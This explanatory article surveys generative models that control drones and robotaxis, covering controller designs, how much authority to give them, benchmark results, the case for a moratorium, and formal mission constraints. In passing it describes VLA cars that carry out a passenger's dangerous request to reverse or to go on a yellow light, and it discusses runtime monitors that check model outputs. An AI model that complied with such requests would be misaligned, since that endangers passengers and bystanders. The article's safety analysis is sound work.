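# Generative AI controlling drones and vehicles: alignment, regulation and accountability

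## What generative controllers are and where they are used

A generative controller is a generative model whose output determines how a vehicle or drone moves. Generative models learn the patterns in a large body of data and produce new data of the same kind. The best known are large language models, which learn from text and write text. Engineers have adapted generative models to produce output that a machine can act on, such as a list of places to fly to, a path for the next few seconds, or a command to steer or brake. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) distinguishes virtual agency, where a model's output stays on a screen, from physical agency, where it moves something. Many of the same faults occur in both, but when a model controls a vehicle, an error such as wrongly describing a junction as clear can cause a crash rather than only mislead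 a reader.

The model is only one part of the machine. A car also has sensors, brakes, maps and a lot of other software. If the hardware and software together can perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, they form an automated driving system (ADS). The conditions the system is designed for, such as places, weather and speeds, are its operational design domain (ODD). The company that builds a model into a vehicle or drone is the integrator, and the model may well come from another firm.

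### The conventional stack

Before learned models took over more of the work, self-driving cars and autonomous drones ran on a chain of separate programs, and many still do. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning searches for a path that reaches the goal and avoids the objects, and control converts the path into steering angles or motor speeds. Perception and planning typically repeat about ten times a second, while control runs tens of times a second in a car and several hundred in a small drone, which would tumble if its motors were adjusted less often. Each program could itself consist of several modules. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo recalls an industry that had one module for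 pedestrians, another for cars and another for green lights, and calls the result unmaintainable at scale.

The chain lets engineers set explicit limits. For example, they can write a no-fly zone into the planner as a polygon, and the planner discards every path that crosses it. The limit is only as reliable as the map and the position estimate, but anyone who opens the planner can find the polygon. In a generative controller, the same limit may exist only as a sentence in the model's input or a pattern in its training data, in which case no line of code enforces it.

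### Three kinds of generative controller

The most limited kind of generative controller is a language model that writes a mission plan. For a delivery, an ordering system might send the model a text with the parcel's weight, the address, the weather and a list of closed airspace. The model outputs an ordered list of waypoints with heights, or a short program that calls functions such as "take off" and "fly to". Ordinary software reads the plan and passes it to the autopilot, which flies the drone. The model runs once per mission, and again if something changes, such as the wind or the closed zones. A large model can take seconds to answer, and a drone at 15 metres a second covers 75 metres in five seconds, so the autopilot or another fast component has to avoid obstacles. The model's appeal is its common-sense knowledge. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi describe conventional robots as brittle in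 unfamiliar settings, and say this knowledge lets a robot connect a spoken command with a place and a sequence of steps.

A trajectory generator works at a lower level of control. It takes in the current scene and outputs one or more candidate paths for the next few seconds. The vehicle follows the first stretch of one path, then the cycle repeats, several times a second in traffic. A generative model is useful here because there is often more than one good path. If a crate lies in the middle of a wide road, half the drivers in the training data may have passed it on the left and half on the right, and a model trained to output the average path will hit the crate. A diffusion model avoids this by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps until a smooth path remains. Different starting noise leads to different paths, so a handful of runs should produce paths on both sides of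 the crate.

The system then needs a way to choose among the candidates, and the model may not provide one. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) evaluated Alpamayo 1.5, an openly released driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, and drew 16 paths from it for each camera frame. The paper notes that the released model supplies no cost, confidence or likelihood for ranking them, so the evaluation scored the first path for accuracy and collisions. An integrator who wanted the safest of the 16 would have to build a method for ranking them by safety.

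The third kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and text and outputs actions, often with a written explanation. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a perception module, a "brain" and an action module. The brain is now usually a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and writes text. Designers have two main ways to produce actions. They can split the range of each control into bins and have the model predict the next bin as it would the next word, or they can attach a diffusion-type generator that produces continuous values, which gives smoother motion but makes training more demanding.

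*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier member of the Alpamayo family, sets out a full cycle. Several cameras deliver their recent frames, and the car's own sensors its recent motion. An encoder converts the frames into tokens, the units a language model processes, and the model completes the sequence

$$[o_{\text{image}},\ o_{\text{egomotion}},\ \text{Reason},\ \tau]$$

from left to right. First comes a short text linking what the cameras show to a driving decision, then the trajectory τ, which depends on everything before it, the text included. The trajectory has 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, a little over six seconds of driving. The underlying representation is a list of accelerations $a^i$ and path curvatures $\kappa^i$, from which the waypoints follow by simple motion equations. For speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and time step $\Delta t$, a basic version is

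$$v^{i+1} = v^i + a^i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta^{i+1} = \theta^i + \kappa^i v^i\,\Delta t.$$

The equations limit a path built this way to movements a car can physically make, so it cannot jump sideways. The path can still take the car through a red light, because the equations do not include rules about what is permitted.

NVIDIA reports that a cycle took 99 milliseconds in its own road tests, which allows about ten cycles a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car moves 1.4 metres during each cycle. Speed is still a problem for the design. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) had to cut the reasoning to a single pass to remove the main delay, after which the diffusion step was the bottleneck. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to do the job alone.

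These kinds of controller overlap. For example, Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) whose last stage is a trajectory generator. In end-to-end driving, one learned model maps sensor data to a trajectory or controls, with no hand-built modules in between. A VLA is usually end-to-end, but an end-to-end network that computes a single steering angle need not be generative.

### Two machines and their constraints

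Consider a delivery drone whose route a language model chooses. It carries parcels of a kilogram or two across a town, and a standard autopilot flies the waypoints. Its operator sets four mission constraints, limits that the system must respect while doing its task:

- Stay out of the closed airspace around the hospital's helicopter pad.
- Fly no higher than 120 metres above the ground.
- Keep enough battery at every moment to reach a safe landing place.
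- Never lower the parcel while somebody is standing underneath.

The second machine is a robotaxi that a VLA drives, with no human at the wheel. Its constraints are these:

- Keep to the posted speed limit.
- Give way to people on a crossing or about to step onto it.
- Carry passengers only inside the operational design domain.
- Decline any passenger instruction that would make the car do something dangerous.

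Passengers in older robotaxis had no way to talk to the planner. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new class of hazard that arises when they can. For example, a passenger tells the car to reverse, or to go on a yellow light, and the car complies without adequately checking what is behind it or in the junction. The paper provides two templates for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One template is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it carries out safe ones.

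Both machines need a fallback, which is the safe action to take when the operator cannot trust the model. The drone hovers or lands, and the robotaxi pulls over and stops. All eight constraints are in plain language, so an engineer still has to turn each into something a computer can check.

### What alignment means for a controller

Alignment here means that the system pursues its assigned task within its mission constraints, including in situations nobody specified in advance. The task matters as much as the constraints, because a drone that never takes off would satisfy all four constraints without delivering anything.

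The definition also separates alignment from obedience, since the robotaxi that reverses on request does exactly what its passenger asked. It concerns behaviour, whatever the cause, so a car that speeds has broken the constraint whether its camera misread a sign or its training data came from drivers who sped. The cause matters for the repair, which may be a better sensor in the first case and different training in the second.

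Developers train generative models mostly by imitation, to continue a text or a drive the way people did in the data. *Alpamayo-R1* calls this objective a proxy for what the demonstrators wanted, and warns that generative models may therefore depart from what users intend, and may even produce hazardous robot motions. Imitation works best where the data are dense. The proxy and the intention can diverge most under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those in training.

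The most important part of the definition is the phrase about unlisted situations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be free, so a planner that knows only about obstacles and lanes has a legal path past the fire. In Waymo's design, a vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Nobody could list every such case, which is the strongest reason to put a model with broad knowledge in the car, and also why testing the model on listed cases can never fully establish that it is safe.

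### Where such models stand at the end of 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service, which had opened to the public in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo says its vehicles have driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles.

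A generative model does part of that driving. According to Waymo, a fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data while a slower vision-language model interprets the scene. Both feed a decoder that generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. That layer acts as a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model's proposed action and can replace it. A monitor is usually much simpler than the model it checks, but Waymo describes its layer as AI-based, so it is unclear how much simpler this one is.

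Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further than Waymo towards a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes a Waymo vice president saying that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar. Axios adds that the standards Waymo wants would also protect its head start. The companies' designs may differ less than this disagreement suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds Waymo's vision-language work similar to what Tesla and Wayve say about their own systems, except that Waymo adds a fast sensor-fusion module.

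Tesla also carries passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car, but on a much smaller scale than Waymo. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim in July, which depends on what Tesla counts as notable. By the end of September the figure was nearly 2 million miles, about a hundredth of Waymo's. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, citing Electrek, describes zones covering parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly low-speed routes that avoid highways, with safety drivers in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area. These routes are easier to drive than those of a city-wide service. Tesla has also begun building a car without a wheel or pedals, and *Tesla*, a report in the Austrian magazine trend, says the company itself declared that the car complies with US safety rules.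 This is self-certification, unlike type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale.

Wayve's cars began carrying paying passengers in London in September, through Uber. Headlines called the rides autonomous, but Wayve (2026) calls them supervised, and *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026) notes that drivers remain on board. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, relaying Autocar, says the fleet has 15 cars that steer without high-precision local maps or rigidly programmed responses. It also relays that one car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of Whitehall, as if it were the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. The definition of alignment should cover small failures like this, in which the car hits nothing but stops doing its task.

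NVIDIA sells to integrators and runs no taxi service. In January NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1, which has 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In June NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion, takes in views from all round the car, and outputs trajectories, reasoning and high-level decisions such as "yield". Since August a commercial licence has let carmakers and suppliers adapt that model and deploy the result, according to *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型*, a notice from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. In December NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to using Alpamayo for robot navigation. The evidence from real roads is still limited to NVIDIA's own demonstration test of Alpamayo-R1.

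That evidence also applies only indirectly to the models that steer cars. NVIDIA presented the January models as teachers and said that they would not run directly in the vehicle. Developers instead distil them, which means training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Waymo does the same with its own large models. Since the student steers the car, a published result about the teacher shows what the student was trained to copy, but not how well it does so in rare situations.

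The delivery drone has no comparable track record. An integrator could build it now by combining an existing autopilot that follows waypoints with an existing language model that can write them. Support for the design comes from robotics research of the kind Jabbour and Janapa Reddi surveyed. Their survey also lists slow processing and the lack of formal guarantees among the problems with using such a model to control a robot.

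## Deciding how much control to give the model

Before anyone writes a constraint or trains a model, the integrator has to decide how many other systems or people should come between the model's output and the motors. The table lists four arrangements, ordered from the least model authority to the most.

| What the model does | What it gains | Time it has to answer | Worst result of one wrong output |
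|---|---|---|---|
| Plans before departure, and a person reviews the plan | Staff can order a mission in plain language | Minutes | The reviewer misses the error, and the vehicle carries out a bad plan to the end |
| Advises during the mission | The vehicle can react to scenes that no rule covers | About a second | A needless stop, or a badly chosen manoeuvre |
| Proposes trajectories that another component checks | The vehicle can find its way through crowded or ambiguous traffic | About a tenth of a second | A dangerous path that the checker passes |
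| Commands the actuators directly | Fast reactions, with no planner or controller to build | Hundredths of a second in a car, thousandths in a small drone | A swerve into traffic, or a drone that tumbles |

*PEACE* (2026) describes a drone agent with little authority. Its language model plans the whole mission in one pass and is queried again only if an action fails. A separate layer enforces limits such as a maximum altitude and a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. By contrast, most language-model agents query the model before every action, so the drone can't start each step of the flight until the model has responded.

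An advisory model picks a manoeuvre and leaves the execution to other software. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for a simulated car. Once a second, a language model reads a description of the traffic and chooses whether to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake an obstacle, or stop and wait. Before the model chooses, the software removes options that make no sense, such as merging into a lane that does not exist. A rule-based planner then computes the trajectory ten times a second.

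*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model propose the path itself. The model, LAD, scores a fixed vocabulary of trajectories in one pass and adjusts the best one. A rule-based scorer then chooses between this trajectory and the candidates from a rule-based planner, RAD. LAD takes 43 milliseconds to produce a plan alone, 102 if it first writes ten tokens of reasoning and 222 if it writes forty. In 222 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves three metres. Many earlier driving language models managed only two or three plans a second. The comparison somewhat favours LAD, because it is given a map and a list of objects, so its times exclude the time needed for cameras and perception.

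Direct control is mostly a research topic for drones. Its drawbacks, according to *PEACE*, include opacity and the need for a lot of specialised training data. It adds little in a car, since ordinary controllers already turn a path into steering angles well.

The more authority a model has over the vehicle, the less time each of its errors tends to last. A bad route lasts the whole flight, while a bad trajectory lasts a tenth of a second if the next one is good. Often the next one is also bad, because a shadow that looks like a lorry in one frame will still look like one in the next nine.

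### The argument for a moratorium

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, rejects all four arrangements for weapons. She wants governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict hallucinations, which are outputs that a model fabricates in whole or in part. She extends the argument to all safety-critical systems, which are those that can directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. These include the delivery drone and the robotaxi.

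Cummings divides the reasoning a machine needs into skills, rules, knowledge and expertise, in order of rising uncertainty. Keeping a drone level is a skill. Flying within an assigned area and taking pictures there follows rules. Knowledge-based reasoning is needed when the rules no longer fit and the machine has to judge from incomplete information. Her example is an American MQ-9 drone in 2023, which had no rule for a Russian jet dumping fuel on it. Expertise is for cases with no obvious solution and many unknowns, such as deciding in wartime whether a factory with a "baby milk" sign really makes baby milk. She argues that conventional automation and older machine learning handle skills and rules reliably, but that no drone manages the upper two levels, so people supervise drones remotely.

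Developers want to use generative models for these upper levels, where her argument about hallucination applies. She cites fabrication rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis. Researchers disagree about how to measure hallucination and whether anyone can solve it. A developer who adds such a model to help a machine cope with uncertainty therefore adds more uncertainty at levels where mistakes can kill people.

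The rates she cites count false statements in text, and nobody can convert them into a rate of bad waypoints. Her evidence from driving is more relevant. She reports that in federal crash data, self-driving cars that braked for objects that were not there caused about twice as many crashes as cars that missed real ones. She also calls these false detections hallucinations, but they come from computer vision, so they are evidence against learned perception in general, including in a conventional stack.

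Cummings objects to the usual remedy of having a person watch the machine, because remote operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure soon run out of attention and then tend to follow the machine's recommendation without question. The objection is strong when a supervisor must catch a robotaxi's bad trajectory within a second. It is weaker when a dispatcher has two minutes to study a drone's route on a map, though a dispatcher who approves 200 routes a day, nearly all of them fine, will probably stop studying them.

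### Planning and spatial reasoning since GPT-4

Her evidence that generative models cannot plan is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found a route in 10.3%. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best conventional planner 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-4.1 only 20. The conventional planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors. The result is therefore encouraging for planning before departure but provides little evidence about planning in traffic.

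Route-finding has improved too. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, asked models to draw a path around obstacles on a grid of text characters, 100 times per map. GPT-5 succeeded every time on the complete maps, while GPT-4o failed every time on the two harder ones. On a map where every route to the goal crossed a cell whose contents were unknown, GPT-5 succeeded in 93 of 100 runs. Its failures included diagonal moves, which the instructions had forbidden.

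Even the perfect scores leave a lot of room for failure. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each run, it gets through 100 runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for a 95% confidence interval, gives

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.036.$$

The test cannot rule out a failure rate of 3.6%, which would mean about seven bad plans a day for an operator making 200 daily deliveries.

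Spatial reasoning is still uneven in the newest models. On *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, but five of the eight models completed fewer than half. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand relations such as connected, enclosed and knotted. All 13 models did better at answering questions about a scene than at acting in one. On the acting tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. This is very fast progress, but even the highest score would still be too low to be useful in flight.

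In one of their question types, the model sees a picture of a fence from above and has to name the animals inside it. This is the same problem as finding which of the drone's waypoints are inside a no-fly zone. GPT-6 Astra answered 35.3% of these questions correctly. Once the coordinates are known, a few lines of ordinary code solve the problem exactly, so an integrator has no reason to leave it to the model. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) found a similar split on grid routes with extra rules, where standard algorithms handle the navigation and the models mostly fail on the rules. The best model it tested, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16% and people solved 98%, but that model is far behind the current leaders.

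Models can score much higher than this on drone benchmarks, and several from 2025 have a 100% success rate on *α³-Bench* (2026). However, *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) criticizes this benchmark and two similar ones for scoring the model inside their own simulators. None of the three sends commands to real autopilot firmware through a safety layer that can refuse them.

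Generative models can plan, and the best of them plan about as well as specialised software, but none of these results supports using a model's plan without checking it. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, and that the model may fail to find a plan when one exists. They dealt with the first problem by discarding every plan that failed validation. A drone operator can do the same while the drone is still on the ground, when rejecting a plan only causes a delay.

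### Same input, different output

Cummings also argues that neural networks are non-deterministic, and writes that their outputs will differ on every run, even with the same input. As a general statement this is false. A trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so the same input produces the same scores. The variation comes from decoding, the step that turns scores into output. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software usually draws one at random with probability

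$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the token with the highest score always wins and the output repeats. Ge and colleagues tested every model at zero, and LAD always takes its top-scored trajectory. A diffusion model repeats its path if the engineers fix the starting noise. Parallel hardware can still cause small differences by adding numbers in a different order, but an integrator who controls the onboard computer can remove most of these.

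When random sampling is left on, a model's answers to the same input can differ widely. Han and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same map, with one unknown cell, 100 times. In 27 runs it concluded that no path existed, and in most of the others it drew one. The test accepted both answers because the model could assume that the cell was either passable or blocked. A drone operator would want the model to treat unknown areas the same way every time.

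Fixed decoding is of limited help because a camera never delivers exactly the same image twice. In use, the important measure is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their planning tasks with a random string, which leaves the logic of the task unchanged. GPT-5 then solved 25.9% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.7% fewer, while names make no difference to conventional planners. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of mazes from images and 90% when it received the correct maze as a text grid.

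These changes in presentation are much bigger than sensor noise, so they do not prove that a speck of dirt on a lens will make a robotaxi crash. They do support part of Cummings's point, however. A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be hard to predict, because success on one version of a problem is weak evidence about another version. Repeatability also has a drawback in a fleet, where every car with the same model will make the same mistake at the same junction. Its main benefit is that engineers can reproduce a fault afterwards and study it.

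### The need for real-world exposure

Cummings herself states the best objection to a moratorium. She concedes that systems built on neural networks mature only through exposure to the real world, and that simulation alone would probably never be enough. For example, nobody knew how common phantom braking was until self-driving cars were on the road and someone collected the data. A moratorium would cut off the experience developers need to meet its conditions.

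She proposes both a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges where developers can stage difficult cases under controlled conditions. She points out that drones had 30 years of military development before their first deployment, self-driving cars had four, and generative AI had none. Test ranges would help, but engineers can stage only the cases they anticipate, and they did not anticipate phantom braking.

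Other safety researchers share her worry without asking for a ban. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, writes that using generative AI to turn spoken instructions into a car's movements could be extremely dangerous, and that the technology has almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software depends on. He asks for laboratory research, standards across industries and specialised safety analysis first. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi propose safety scorecards that would let buyers compare the risks of different models.

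The levels of authority suggest another option, which a ban on all of them would rule out. An integrator can run the model in a working vehicle and record what it would have done while the existing planner drives. This tests the model on real streets without letting its hallucinations affect the vehicle. The test can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the model's choices, so the model eventually has to drive, but by then the integrator would know a good deal about how often it hallucinates objects such as lorries.

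### Rare situations

Proponents of learned models argue that a moratorium would sacrifice some safety, because vehicles would lose the models' help in scenes like Waymo's burning vehicle. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes such models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes. Measured comparisons are less favourable to the models than this argument suggests.

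*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that good rule-based planners beat purely learned ones in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's own choices determine what happens next. Most of those scenes were ordinary, so Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan, a set of 80 simulated scenes with construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and forced lane changes. The best rule-based planner's score fell from 92 on ordinary scenes to 42 on interPlan. The table gives this and later interPlan scores.

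| Planner | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes waypoints | 16–22 | Hallgarten and colleagues |
| Best other learned planner | 25 | Hallgarten and colleagues |
| Rule-based planner that cannot change lanes | 42 | Hallgarten and colleagues |
| Language model that picks manoeuvres for that planner | 40–53 | Hallgarten and colleagues |
| LAD, a language model that picks trajectories | 40 | Ghosh and colleagues |
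| RAD, a rule-based planner that can change lanes | 72 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| RAD and LAD combined | 74 | Ghosh and colleagues |

In 2024 the results seemed to favour giving a language model some authority, since the best advisory planner scored 53. Two years later, a planner with better rules scored far higher. Ghosh and colleagues let their rule-based planner change lanes, search for a new route at every step and relax some road rules when something blocks the way. They conclude that many scenes considered difficult only required better manoeuvring. Adding a language model raised the score by two points, which could be chance on a test of 80 scenes.

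However, InterPlan gives zero both for a collision and for getting stuck behind an obstacle, although a passenger would much prefer to get stuck. In the lane-change scenes, adding the best advisory model to the rule-based planner raised both the score and the number of collisions. The car reached the correct lane in 43% of these scenes, up from none, but avoided collisions in only 87%, down from 100%.

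The benchmark also favours rules in at least two ways. Rule-based planners of this family rate each candidate path $\pi$ with a formula of the form

$$J(\pi) = C_{\text{collision}} \cdot C_{\text{road}} \cdot C_{\text{progress}} \cdot \sum_k w_k C_k(\pi),$$

in which a collision, leaving the drivable area or failing to progress drags down the whole score, and the sum covers matters such as speed and comfort. The formula deliberately follows the simulator's official metrics, so the planner optimises nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The simulated traffic also follows simple rules similar to the planner's own. *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the traffic react more realistically, and the rule-based planners lost points.

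More importantly, every planner in these tests receives a finished list of objects, in which the burning vehicle would appear as an ordinary stationary one. The tests therefore don't measure the knowledge that is supposed to justify using a VLA. Some tests do use camera images, but *SteerVLA* (2026), for example, reports beating another learned model on rare scenes and doesn't include a rule-based planner in the comparison. VLAs also struggle with some rare scenes. *CLAP* (2026) shows one case in which a VLA drives into a temporary work zone and another in which the car stays stuck behind a parked vehicle.

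Learned models could therefore plausibly help in rare situations, but this benefit is largely unmeasured. The existing measurements favour using good rules and adding a learned model to them.

### Choosing for the drone and the robotaxi

For the delivery drone, the integrator should first ask whether any decision about the route has to be made faster than a person can review it. Usually none does, so the language model can plan the route before departure. The integrator should then ask which constraints ordinary software can check in the finished plan. These include closed airspace, the height limit and the battery reserve, which leaves the dispatcher free to look for more unusual mistakes, such as a delivery to the wrong side of a river. Only a camera can show, at the moment of delivery, whether somebody is standing under the parcel, so the plan should not include the decision to lower it.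 Finally, the integrator should ask whether the drone can wait for a new plan if the wind changes in mid-flight. If it has enough battery to hover for ten seconds, the model can write one, which has to pass the same software checks. If not, the autopilot should fly to the nearest safe landing place without waiting for the model.

Nobody can review a robotaxi's trajectories in advance, so the VLA's level of control should depend on what it adds to the existing planner and whether its output can be checked on the road. If it detects things the planner misses, such as smoke, floodwater or a police officer's hand signals, advice is enough, because the car needs only to slow down, stop or take another road. The planner should also limit how hard and how often this advice can make the car brake, because a car that brakes for imaginary objects risks being hit from behind. If the VLA's advantage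 is that it drives better through crowded junctions, it has to propose trajectories. The integrator should allow this only if another component can judge each trajectory from its own sensor data, without relying on the VLA's description of the scene. Otherwise, the VLA should only give advice.

The passenger's words also reach the model. A passenger may reasonably change the destination or ask to get out, but doesn't need to be able to change a trajectory. The software can offer the reasonable requests as a fixed list.

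## Writing mission constraints that can be checked

A computer cannot check whether a drone has obeyed the instruction "stay clear of the school", because the instruction gives no distance and "the school" could mean the building, the grounds inside the fence or the pavement where parents wait. An engineer has to choose a quantity that the drone can measure, a limit for it and a period during which the limit applies. For example, software can test "remain at least 30 metres from the school fence at all times during the flight" using the drone's position and a stored outline of the fence.

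### From a hazard to a number

Constraints should come from a hazard analysis, a methodical search for the ways a system could hurt somebody. Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and Yu and colleagues applied it to SimLingo, a VLA that drives in a simulator and accepts instructions. They listed its functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and worked out how each could fail. They considered the failures in nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each hazardous combination of failure and situation, they judged how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how well people could still prevent it. They wrote safety goals for the top-priority hazards and also recorded what should happen when an instruction is safe.

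One hazard for the delivery drone is that its motors fail near the school and it falls into the playground. If it is flying at a height of 20 metres and a speed of 10 metres a second when they fail, it takes about two seconds to fall and travels about 20 metres forward. Adding 5 metres for wind and 5 for errors in the position estimate gives the 30 metres in the rule. The calculation holds only up to that height and speed, so the engineer also has to limit both near the school.

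### Temporal logic and the robustness score

Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time. In its linear form, basic statements are true or false at each moment, and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine them. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit street 5 without ever entering parking lot 2. The formula combines "eventually street 5" with "always not parking lot 2".

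Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities and adds time limits. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) credits it to Maler and Nickovic (2004). For a flight of $T$ seconds, the school rule becomes

$$\varphi = G_{[0,T]}\,(d \ge 30),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the fence in metres and $G$ means "always". The operator $F$ means "eventually", so $F_{[0,600]}$ in front of "at the address" requires the drone to arrive within ten minutes.

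A yes-or-no check gives the same result for a path that comes 2 metres too close and one that crosses the playground. Fainekos and Pappas proposed also measuring how far a signal is from violating the formula, and Donzé and Maler (2010) developed the idea further in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The resulting robustness score, $\rho$, is positive when the signal satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative when the signal violates it. Under the definitions in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the score of "$d$ is at least 30" is $d - 30$. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

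Suppose the drone measures distances of 55, 42, 33 and 28 metres from the fence. Then

$$\rho = \min(55-30,\ 42-30,\ 33-30,\ 28-30) = \min(25,\ 12,\ 3,\ -2) = -2 \text{ m},$$

so the flight violated the rule by 2 metres. If the drone had turned away after the third measurement and come no closer, the score would have been 3 metres. A gust that shifted the path by less than that would not have caused a violation.

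The score does not account for duration, so a drone that spends one second at 28 metres gets the same score as one that hovers there for ten minutes. It also covers only the moments of measurement, so it can miss movement between them. At 10 metres a second, a drone can move 5 metres closer and back between readings taken a second apart. When a formula joins the fence rule to the battery reserve with "and", taking the minimum means comparing metres with percentages, so the engineer has to put both on a common scale first.

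### A safe following distance

A fixed distance would be a poor rule for the robotaxi, because the gap it needs depends on speed. German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly, a provision that *SanDRA* (2025) uses as its example of a traffic rule to formalise. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, provides a formula for such a distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive it from a bad case in which the front car brakes hard while the rear car accelerates until it reacts, and then brakes only gently:

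$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\, t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}}\, t^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{accel}}\, t)^2}{2\, a_{\text{gentle}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\, a_{\text{hard}}} \right]_+$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $t$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car accelerates during that time.
- $a_{\text{gentle}}$ is the least it brakes afterwards.
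- $a_{\text{hard}}$ is the most the front car brakes.
- $[\ ]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. With both cars at 20 metres a second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s², the result is

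$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}.$$

This is about a two-second gap. The distance depends heavily on the assumed values. A response time of one second raises it to 56.5 metres. If the robotaxi had to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, it would need 65.4 metres, and other drivers would constantly move into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulation to set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

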